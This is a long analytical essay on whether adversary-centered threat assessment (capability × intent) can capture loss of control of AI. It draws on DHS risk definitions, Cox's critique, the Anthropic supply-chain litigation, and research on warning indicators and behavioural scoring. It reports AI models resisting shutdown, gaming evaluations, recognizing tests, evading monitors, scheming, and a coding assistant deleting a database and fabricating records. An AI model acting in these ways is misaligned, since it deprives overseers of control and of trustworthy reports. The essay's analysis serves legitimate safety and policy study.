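# Adversary-centered threat assessment and the risk of losing control of AI

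## How security institutions define a threat, and what losing control of AI means

Governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies use threat assessment to judge who might harm them and how seriously to take each possibility. Analysts usually assess an actor's capability, meaning what it is able to do, and its intent, meaning what it wants or is willing to do. The method was developed for hostile states, and analysts have since applied it to terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees. Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) does not obviously fit this method. A government or company builds an AI system for its own purposes and then finds that it can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. This can happen without a foreign power being involved and without anyone intending it. Whether a method built around adversaries can represent such a danger depends on what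 the method requires and on what "loss of control" means, and both are less settled than the frequent use of the terms suggests.

### Capability and intent

Defense analysts have long worked with an adage, that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to what appears to be its source, a 1958 article on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer:

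threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Shortened versions of Singer's formula tend to omit two of its features. Singer wrote about perception, so capability and intent are both estimates that one government makes about another, and either can be wrong. He also multiplied them, so if one falls to zero, the perceived threat disappears, however large the other is. Advocates of disarmament could therefore try to reduce either one. Singer chose capability, and proposed that states transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. As Greenhough notes, the proposal did not catch on, and the Cold War ended through a change in estimated intent, which disappeared when the Soviet Union fell even though the missiles remained.

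Analysts estimate capability and intent separately, partly because the two rest on different evidence. Capability consists largely of forces, equipment, technology and command systems, many of which an analyst can count. Intent is psychological, so analysts have to infer it from signals, past conduct and what leaders appear to believe about their own situation. Neither estimate can replace the other. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, so even a complete inventory of a country's nuclear equipment would not show what the country intends to do with it. British nuclear weapons could destroy American cities, but Washington does not worry about them because it sees almost no intent to attack.

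When a rival's intent is hidden or could change quickly, analysts often judge the threat by the rival's capability instead. An army takes years to build and is hard to conceal, while a government or its intentions can change overnight. Leaders also lie about their plans and sometimes have not settled them. Planning against what a rival could do protects a state from surprises about the rival's intent, but applied strictly, it treats every well-armed neighbor as a threat.

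### Threats and hazards in the DHS lexicon

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deals with hurricanes as well as terrorists, and needed definitions that covered both. Its Risk Lexicon (DHS, 2010), a glossary for its staff and partners, defines capability as the "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective" and intent as "a state of mind or desire to achieve an objective". A hazard is a "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty". The lexicon defines a threat broadly, as any event, person, organization or act, whether natural or caused by people, that could do harm or shows signs that it could. On that wording alone, a storm or a faulty AI model would qualify.

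DHS narrows the definition in its annotations. It explains that a threat is directed at a target, while a hazard is not, and that an adversary may have intent without capability, but a threat has both. In calculations, analysts treat the threat of a deliberate attack as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, given the adversary's intent and capability. For other hazards, they use the likelihood that the hazard will occur. Singer's formula requires the narrower sense of threat, a possible harm traced to an actor and judged by that actor's intent and capability.

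The DHS lexicon also distinguishes adaptive risks from non-adaptive ones. Adaptive risks include threats that people cause intentionally, such as terrorism, transnational crime and insider threats (harm done by someone with authorized access). The people behind these threats can change their behavior in response to defenses. Non-adaptive risks come from natural and technological hazards, whose physical characteristics do not change in response to countermeasures. A tornado, for example, does not change its path because a town has built shelters. An AI system that behaved differently under monitoring would be a technological hazard with adaptive behavior. DHS wrote the two definitions with people and physical processes in mind, and neither covers such a system.

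### Where threat sits in the risk formula

A security institution also wants to know how exposed it is and how much damage would follow, and for that analysts use a wider formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank study of AI and global security, describes a typical framing in the US intelligence community and at DHS that separates threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that create a path to harm. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let the harm through, and consequence is the harm itself. Singer's two factors, intention and capability, are therefore both part of threat.

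A worked example in the lexicon shows how the terms combine. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone attempts to attack a system, a 10 percent chance that the guards fail to stop the attempt, and a 30 percent chance that the security equipment fails too. The 5 percent is the threat. The vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. Multiplied together they give a 0.15 percent chance of a successful attack. DHS then adds a natural disaster, with a 20 percent chance of damaging the same system, and the chance of damage from either cause becomes

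1 − (0.8 × 0.9985) = 0.2012

or about 20 percent. To arrive at a risk, the analyst still has to weigh that figure by the consequence, in lives or money. The numbers are only illustrative, but the structure is instructive. The arithmetic has room for a danger with no attacker, and in this case nearly all of the expected damage comes from one. The disaster enters by a separate branch, however, with no estimate of intent and none of capability.

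The disaster branch needs a probability from some other source, usually the record of past events in the case of natural hazards. Terrorism analysts lack a good record of such events. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) recommends that they make up for this with expert judgment, game theory and Bayesian techniques, which revise an initial estimate as evidence comes in. Someone assessing loss of control of AI also has few past cases, and must first decide which branch the danger belongs on. Existing practice gives little guidance on that choice. The Federation of American Scientists defines threat by actors and intentions, but its first example of the formula is polio, a virus, which has no intentions. It also cautions that the formula is a heuristic, since threat, vulnerability and consequence influence one another.

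### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. It fits easily into threat assessment because the person or group has the intent and the AI system adds to their capability. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or operators intended, and it requires no malicious human. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system.

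Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but neither implies the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats misalignment as something that makes loss of control more likely, alongside abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. A misaligned system without those abilities may remain correctable. People can also lose control of a system that is unpredictable but has no goal contrary to theirs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. That definition includes systems that are only unpredictable, but the paper sets them aside to concentrate on systems that seek power.

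Sources disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording because that wording limits emergency planning to catastrophic cases.

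*Signals in the Noise*, a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, instead treats it as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that circumvents one of its guardrails is technically already a case of loss of control. The paper also cites the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank that grades its warnings from 0 to 5.

The choice between the strict and loose definitions matters to a security agency. The scenarios that meet the strict definition are hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. The loose definition also covers many actual cases, most of them minor. An official who multiplied the frequency of these cases by the severity of the strict-definition scenarios would get an alarming but meaningless number.

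### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report divided loss of control into active and passive forms, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarizes the distinction. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, under competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' judgment, and in effect stop exercising control they could have kept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both forms in its definition.

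Active loss of control is the case that most resembles an adversary. The *Singapore Consensus* splits its assessment much as Singer did. Researchers are to study an AI system's capabilities for undermining control and, separately, its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses them. However, a propensity is a tendency that testers can look for in behavior, while DHS defines intent as a state of mind, and it is not obvious that propensity can stand in for intent. The terms used for intent can also be ambiguous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only "unintentional" active loss of control, and a footnote explains that the word describes the humans, who did not intend to lose control, rather than the AI.

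Loss of control also overlaps with misuse. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, which can pursue goals with little supervision. In that case, an analyst would at least have a human decision to examine.

Passive loss of control gives an adversary-centered assessment much less to examine. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control, and that they usually mean control of the AI system itself. They propose instead that people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who has an excellent harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry.

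They break this ability down into four requirements. A person, an organization or a society must be able to set and revise goals. It must have a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. It must have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. And the goals of its parts must agree sufficiently with one another and with the goals of the whole. Control fails when any of these requirements isn't met. For example, if a finance ministry's officials rely on AI forecasts that they can no longer check, the ministry's sensing is impaired, and it may miss its goals even though no system has resisted an instruction.

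Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because enough disruption can also cause the loss. They also treat control as relative to who is supposed to have it and at what level, so a department may lose control of a task while the government above it keeps its own. This describes the passive case better than a definition based only on whether an AI system has escaped its constraints. However, they say the potential for such losses has "existed for a long time", at levels of AI far below superintelligence, and so broad a definition gives an agency little help in deciding what counts as an emergency.

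### The question and four answers

When a state or company loses control of its own AI, intent is uncertain if the loss is active and may be missing if it is passive. The Federation of American Scientists similarly notes that people who do not regard AI as an actor see worries about controlling it as exaggerated, while people who think it may become one see frameworks built for ordinary misuse as incomplete. This leaves open whether adversary-centered assessment can represent loss of control at all, or whether it turns attention toward foreign rivals, theft and misuse, where an actor is easy to identify.

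Some critics hold that the formula leaves out misaligned AI because there is no hostile party to assess. Others think analysts can assess a misaligned AI system as a threat actor in its own right, with capabilities and something close enough to intent. Some engineers argue that misalignment is a hazard and so calls for assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system will behave as required under stated conditions. Defenders of current priorities answer that foreign rivals and misuse are more pressing and rightly come first.

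## The view that the formula leaves misaligned AI out

Critics of adversary-centered assessment argue that it overlooks misaligned AI because Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent. An analyst who decides that a machine has no intent must then conclude that it poses no threat, whatever it can do. Yet a machine can do harm without intending any. An article in HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, explains that modern machine-learning systems develop their own strategies for meeting an objective rather than being programmed in the usual sense, and that the objective may be badly specified or wrongly learned. The article warns that these control problems get less attention than "nefarious actors" and could be at least as dangerous.

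### A zero for intent

Suppose an analyst scores capability and intent from 0 to 1. A foreign rival gets 0.5 for capability and 0.6 for intent. An AI system under development at home gets 0.9 for capability, and the analyst must also score its intent.

| Case | Capability | Intent | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rival | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| AI system, intent coded as none | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| AI system, intent coded as slight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
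| AI system, intent coded as unknown | 0.9 | ? | no result |

The rival outranks the AI system in both cases that produce a number, but only because of the intent score the analyst entered. With any intent score above one third, the AI system would come first. If "unknown" means anything from 0 to 1, the threat lies between 0 and 0.9, so either could rank first. The method has no rule for choosing among these entries. A zero might mean that testers looked for harmful tendencies and found none, or that the analyst believes machines cannot have intent, which is not a finding about this system.

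An intent score of zero also makes the evidence about capability irrelevant. Raising the rival's capability by 0.1 raises its threat score by 0.06, but raising the AI system's capability from 0.9 to 1.0 does not change its score while its intent stays at zero. The wider formula for risk multiplies the threat score by the consequence, so the risk would also be zero, even if the consequence were catastrophic.

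The analyst could drop intent and rank by capability alone, as analysts sometimes do with secretive rivals. The AI system would then outrank the rival, 0.9 to 0.5. However, so would every equally capable AI system, including those that behave reliably, so the score would no longer help anyone decide which systems to worry about.

### Cox's objection to multiplying

Even a defensible number for intent might not produce a sound ranking. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, examined methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect against terrorists, including one that DHS used. He argued that these methods can fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, restate one of his reasons, which is that the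 formula omits correlations among its terms that can reverse its rankings.

The point follows from elementary statistics. For two uncertain quantities,

average of (capability × intent) = average capability × average intent + covariance

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. An analyst who estimates each factor separately and multiplies the estimates leaves out their covariance. Cox wrote about threat, vulnerability and consequence, but the same algebra applies to capability and intent.

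Some invented numbers show how this could affect AI. Suppose the analyst thinks a future system is equally likely to turn out weak and harmless (capability 0.2, intent 0) or strong and dangerous (capability 1.0, intent 0.8). Its average capability is 0.6 and its average intent is 0.4, so the product is 0.24, below the rival's 0.30. But if the analyst calculates the threat in each case and then takes the average, the result is

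(0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.40

and the AI system ranks above the rival.

It is an open question whether more capable AI systems are more likely to act harmfully. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent. It also describes the argument for a connection, that a system with almost any ambitious objective may have reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A more capable system would be better able to recognize those reasons and act on them. If that argument is right, an analyst cannot estimate a system's intent without considering its capability.

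A model's capability can also distort the evidence about its intent. Some models recognize when they are being tested, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as a complication for safety evaluation. If more capable models do this more often, testers may underestimate harmful tendencies in the systems where a mistake would matter most. Brown and Cox describe a similar problem with human attackers. An attacker who learns where the defenders expect an attack can choose a different target, which makes the defenders' estimate worse than a random guess.

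Cox's remedy is harder to apply to AI than his criticism. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, he recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses a defense accordingly. This requires a reasonable idea of what the attacker wants, which analysts often have for terrorist groups but developers may not have for a misaligned system.

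### Agencies and laws that need an adversary

The institutional version of this view holds that agencies built to deal with adversaries would have trouble with loss of control however their analysts scored the risk. American foreign-intelligence agencies mainly collect information on foreign governments, organizations and people, and the law limits what they may gather on Americans, so a training run at an American company is not a normal target for them. After an incident, investigators try to attribute it to someone, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that harm from interacting AI systems may be hard to trace to any single component or actor. Some legal powers also apply only where there is an adversary.

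One such power, in Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems. The Secretary must first determine in writing that this is necessary to reduce "supply chain risk" and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The section defines supply chain risk as "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system to spy on it or degrade it. The same definition appears in Title 50 and in a standard notice to bidders in the Pentagon's procurement rules, DFARS's *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022).

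Section 3252 does not define "adversary", but on an ordinary reading of the word, the section would not cover a model that pursues the wrong objective despite a loyal developer's best efforts. Such a model might disrupt a military system as badly as a saboteur could, but the Secretary would need another legal power to act against it.

In 2026 the government did use Section 3252 against an AI developer, but not because of misalignment. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of Defense, which wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which it told officials Claude could not yet carry out reliably. President Trump and Secretary Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the designation covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products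 and services. It therefore applied to the whole supplier rather than to a particular model.

A federal judge ruled in August that this designation was unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition and that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism. The court also accepted as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk is greater when they act with little supervision. This comes close to describing misalignment, but it could not justify singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government still relied on only one factor specific to Anthropic, which was whether officials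 could trust the company.

Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington over its designation under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On September 25, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The act refers to the risk that a person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The court held that this definition does not require a finding of malice (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could extend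 a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers to domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The Washington ruling weakens the institutional argument because it shows that a security power can apply without hostile intent, though it still requires an actor. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court relied on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to push updates to it. It would be much harder to describe a harmful tendency as manipulation by a person if nobody at the company had chosen it or knew how to remove it.

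### Misuse, accident and structure

A government could include misaligned systems in its assessments and still overlook the reasons people build and deploy them unsafely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticize the common practice of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. They define accidents as harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways, which would include harms from misalignment. In their view, both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. This focus narrows the remedies to restraining the malicious person or making the engineer more careful.

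Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. They argue that in many situations the danger would be about the same even if any one person had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They also cite a prominent but disputed interpretation of the First World War, in which European railways ran as intended but their interlocking schedules forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization.

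Their most detailed example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned those brakes off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. No one intended to hurt anyone, and a better vision system would not have prevented the death.

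Military competition can create the same kind of pressure between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a significant risk of accidents but expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. This suggests that threat assessment could increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is a more serious criticism than that it omits the risk. A government that accurately estimates a rival's AI capability as high could deploy its own systems sooner and with less testing. The added risk at home would not appear in the assessment.

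Later writers have found it hard to draw boundaries between these categories. A participant in the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence between accident and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the structural category becomes vague if it covers only risks in which structural causes are especially important. The Uber crash could reasonably go under accident, negligence or structure. This overlap makes the categories awkward for keeping statistics, but it does not affect the claim that an assessment confined to hostile actors would miss the pressures that led to the crash.

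### The formula as a set of questions

Defenders of the formula can reply that critics take it too literally. The Federation of American Scientists, which treats the wider risk formula as a heuristic, discusses AI systems as possible actors without assigning them an intent score. Analysts can likewise use the formula as a reminder to find out what a system can do and what it tends to do. Because they are not calculating a score, not knowing the system's intent is a reason to investigate. The federation also advises policymakers to ask whether a proposal treats humans, AI systems or both as the relevant actor. Answering that question makes explicit the choice that the worked example left to the analyst.

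This is a good answer to the zero-intent problem, which disappears if nobody multiplies the formula's terms. It is less convincing against Cox. In the terrorism debate, Ezell, who defended such methods, cited the maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Brown and Cox replied that there was no guarantee this one was useful, since nobody had shown that it gave better results than chance. Analysts who use the formula only to generate questions can avoid that objection, but agencies have to divide limited money and staff among dangers, so someone will eventually rank the answers.

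The reply does little to answer the institutional argument. An analyst can treat "intent" as a prompt for further questions, but a Secretary who invokes Section 3252 has to satisfy a definition that contains the word "adversary". An analyst who records an AI system's intent as "unknown" also still needs someone with the access and authority to find out, and an intelligence agency doesn't gain authority to collect evidence inside an American company by asking better questions. Governments do list dangers without attackers in national risk registers, so the problem is limited to particular agencies and powers.

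## The view that a misaligned AI can be assessed as a threat actor

Other analysts keep the formula and treat a misaligned AI system as a new kind of actor. They think an agency can assess such a system much as it would assess a foreign intelligence service, by studying what it can do, what it tends to pursue and how well anyone can monitor it. They need something observable to enter under intent, so that an analyst does not have to score it as zero or mark it as unknown, but not all of them claim that the system has a mind.

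### From tool to actor

The Federation of American Scientists sets out this position in detail without fully adopting it. Its study, funded by the Future of Life Institute, divides opinion on AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks the technology is overhyped. The "normal technology" camp compares it to steam or electricity and expects the danger to come mainly from the people and institutions that use it. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that act increasingly on their own and may escape human control. Only this last view requires recognizing a new kind of threat actor.

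The study's chapter on threat uses Singer's formula. AI changes both of the formula's factors, capability and intent, even when every actor is human. It adds to capability by letting people run larger operations, process more data and act faster. It complicates intent because people increasingly make decisions with the help of systems they only partly understand. If software selects and ranks three courses of action and a commander freely chooses one, a rival watching the result will have trouble telling what the commander wanted.

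The autonomous-power camp thinks the formula may eventually have to apply to the AI itself. If someone gives a capable system a broad goal, plenty of time and freedom to choose the steps, it may take steps that help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. Even without disliking anyone, the system would become a threat if it pursued a harmful intermediate step and people could not stop it.

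Experiments offer limited support for this argument. When given broad goals and a chance to act against instructions, some models have manipulated the conditions of their evaluation or resisted shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists reports that researchers dispute what these results mean, since many of the tests used artificial settings or may have encouraged the behavior. Critics also distinguish whether a model can behave this way from whether it is likely to do so in ordinary use. In the formula's terms, proof that a model can resist shutdown is evidence of capability, and evidence of intent would have to show how often it resists when nobody has arranged the situation.

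### Weaknesses that create the actor

In most security problems, a threat, such as a terrorist group, is easy to distinguish from a vulnerability, such as a hole in the fence. The Federation of American Scientists argues that advanced AI could blur this distinction, because weaknesses in how people build and supervise a system could produce the threat actor.

This could happen in stages. Developers train a system to score well on something they can measure, such as evaluators' ratings of its answers, and the system may learn to win approval rather than to be accurate. Evaluators then test it, but a system that recognizes a test may learn to pass without revealing how it would behave elsewhere. Finally, an organization gives the system tools, memory, data and elevated permissions, because it would be much less useful without them. Without any outside intrusion, the organization has given a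 system with the wrong objective the means to pursue it.

The wider risk formula treats threat and vulnerability as separate numbers, which doesn't work if one weakness raises both. Suppose poor oversight makes a harmful AI more likely to arise and its actions more likely to succeed, each in direct proportion. Halving the weakness would then cut the risk to a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). Against a foreign attacker whose plans do not depend on the quality of oversight, the same improvement would only halve the risk. Real effects are unlikely to be exactly proportional, but the example supports the federation's conclusion that training goals, evaluation, access controls, monitoring and shutdown procedures belong inside the security boundary. This idea of a threat is also far from Singer's, because the defender helps to create the adversary and may still be able to alter it.

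### Watching for warning signs

If loss of control develops gradually, analysts may be able to see it coming. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose watching for it with indications and warning, a method American intelligence has used since the early Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military buildups. Analysts list the signs that should precede an event, then look for them. A sign on the list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is occurring is called an indication.

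The US military ties both terms to an enemy. In its definition, an indicator is a piece of information that shows what an adversary means to do or is able to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, leave the adversary out. Their indicators are behaviors that could signal progress toward loss of control, and their indications are documented cases, whether from a laboratory or from ordinary use. They list seven indicators:

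- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation, especially of vulnerable users or of the system's own operators
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important information
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorized acquisition of resources, including data, permissions and human help
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an objective that works in training but fails or causes harm in new situations
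- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

A counterintelligence officer would recognize the first five, but goal misgeneralization and drift are closer to mechanical faults. A chatbot may learn to agree with its users because agreement earned high ratings in training, and then fail to correct a dangerous misconception, even though it is not working against anyone. Including such cases makes the list more complete, but then an official could not tell from a warning whether the problem resembles an enemy or a defect.

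To summarize the evidence, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale like the ones governments use for terrorism. Its main criteria are as follows.

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
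| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed control mechanisms, ineffective correction and harm at scale |

A single event can meet criteria for different levels. The paper finds signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a live database and fabricated records. These three indicators, together with concealment and measurable harm, suggest level 4, but the incident was isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. The scale does not specify whether level 4 requires all of its criteria or only some, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

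They also do not assign the monitoring to an agency, though their institute plans to continue its own and they offer the framework to developers, researchers and policymakers. A bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025 would give the Department of Energy a role in evaluating loss-of-control incidents. Cold War analysts could use satellites to photograph Soviet forces without Soviet permission. An AI warning system would depend partly on companies reporting on themselves, because developers hold much of the evidence about their models' behavior.

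Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want the levels of their scale to serve as thresholds for stronger responses, but they attach no particular response to any level and leave mitigation to later publications. In military practice, planners can write a response in advance and have an indication trigger it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. An agency that adopted the scale would therefore have to decide beforehand what to do at level 2 or 3.

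### The insider analogy

The Federation of American Scientists compares a capable AI system with broad permissions to an insider because both have valid credentials and detailed knowledge of the systems around them. A defense designed only against outsiders would not stop either of them.

The comparison fits AI developers particularly well. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine the systems that companies use internally, which may be more advanced than any released system. They worry that a company could unknowingly automate its AI research with a scheming system, which might then accumulate access and resources undetected. They recommend that companies test for scheming before using a system internally and set up dedicated bodies to oversee that use.

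To guard against insiders, security officers give employees only the access they need, record what they do and require a second person to approve dangerous actions. A company can easily apply all of these precautions to an AI system. Other parts of the analogy between insiders and AI systems do not hold.

Investigators screen a job applicant by checking past employment, debts and foreign contacts, and by interviewing people who know the applicant. A new model has no comparable history, but its developer can run it through thousands of simulated situations and examine its internal workings. The model may recognize the simulations, however, so they may not show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and it has no former colleagues who could describe that behavior.

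Counterintelligence officers look for motives such as greed, ideology, resentment and blackmail because these have led people to betray their employers before. A model might instead act against its operators because of an unnoticed error in training. Investigators would then find no foreign handler or grievance, and the usual warning signs in an employee's life would have no equivalent.

The law also treats an employee and a model differently. An employee who considers stealing secrets knows they could go to prison, but a court cannot imprison a model, and it is uncertain whether the prospect of deletion or retraining would influence one. Legal responsibility would have to fall on the developer or operator, so an investigation that began as a search for a disloyal insider could end as a negligence case.

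The analogy is weakest where an organization runs many identical copies of a model. Suppose two officers must both approve a dangerous action, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal. The chance that both are disloyal is 1 in 10,000. If the approvers are instead two copies of one model that share any flaws, the chance that both are disloyal is closer to 1 in 100, and the second approval adds almost no protection. Copies can behave differently when they receive different instructions, so the true figure is probably between the two. Copying also helps the defender. Catching one spy does not identify any other spies, but a developer who finds a flaw in one copy knows that the others probably have it too and can replace them all.

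The analogy also assumes an organization that can revoke the insider's access, which might not hold for self-sustaining AI agents. *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (Euronews, 2026) reported in November on a warning about such agents from the Center for a New American Security.

### Motive, capability and evasion

A framework published in November 2026 attempts to measure whether a model has the characteristics of a threat actor. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, draw on theories from psychology and criminology that explain harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, capability and weak control. They apply the combination to AI models:

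loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

Huang and colleagues replace Singer's intent with misaligned motive, keep capability, and add monitoring evasion. In the DHS example, the chance of getting past the guards described the defender and was part of vulnerability. Huang and colleagues count the chance of evading monitoring as a characteristic of the model, so their score crosses the boundary between threat and vulnerability that the Federation of American Scientists expects AI to blur.

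The evidence also differs. Huang and colleagues calculate all three factors from 29 test tasks rather than estimating a rival's intent from a distance. The motive tasks measure behavior such as self-preservation, power-seeking and a preference for AI interests over human ones. A zero for motive would still make the overall score zero, but it would come from tests rather than an analyst's belief about machines, and other researchers could challenge it with better tests.

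Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and they are small partly because they come from multiplying fractions. A model that scored 0.55 on every factor would receive about 0.17 overall. To test whether the scores were predictive, the researchers also ran the models through 400 contained simulations, counting a failure when a model achieved a harmful objective without an automated monitor catching it. Models with higher scores tended to fail more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios rather than each model's average.

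Capability alone did not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure, which Huang and colleagues link to its greater tendency to evade monitoring. Most models were good at recognizing that they were being observed, but far fewer acted against it. This favors the threat-actor view, because ranking systems by capability alone would rate two models equally even if one needed much closer supervision.

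The study also supports part of Cox's criticism. Cox warned that multiplying separate estimates can mislead when the factors are related. In Alibaba's Qwen models, turning on extended reasoning raised the motive score by 18 to 33 percent and generally raised capability too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore in detail how the factors in their formula interact.

It is less certain that their motive score measures anything like intent. One of its components is sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval at the expense of truth or safety, and this was among the strongest tendencies they found. A model that flatters its users may cause harm, but few analysts would call that hostile intent. In some of the published scenarios, the instructions contain the harmful aim, so a failure may show obedience rather than misalignment. They also built the simulations from the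 same three factors as the score, so the correlation shows that the two sets of tests agree, which is weaker evidence than successfully predicting events outside the laboratory.

### Seeing a mind that may not be there

Calling an AI system an adversary may imply that it has beliefs, plans and hostility. Intelligence analysts are used to inferring an opponent's strategy from a few actions. If they treat one case of a model resisting shutdown as evidence of a strategy, they may expect its next action to be patient and cunning, when the same model might comply with a shutdown the following day.

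Proponents can reply that their methods do not require an AI system to have a mind. Huang and colleagues concede that AI systems "are not human actors" and claim only structural parallels with human conduct. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss a model that behaved differently in training, and they observe that this "does not require malicious intent" and can be a response to the incentives that training creates. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that the danger comes from an AI system's competence rather than from malevolence.

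This is a reasonable defense of the methods, but the vocabulary undermines it. "Scheming", "motive" and "deception" ordinarily describe what people do on purpose, and an official who sees only a list of indicators will probably read them that way. But neutral terms can understate the problem, as when a report mentions only "inconsistent outputs" for a system that regularly hides its errors from its operators. It would help to state how often a system behaved in a certain way and under what conditions, because an official can use that information without first deciding whether the system meant to do it.

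### Remedies made for people and states

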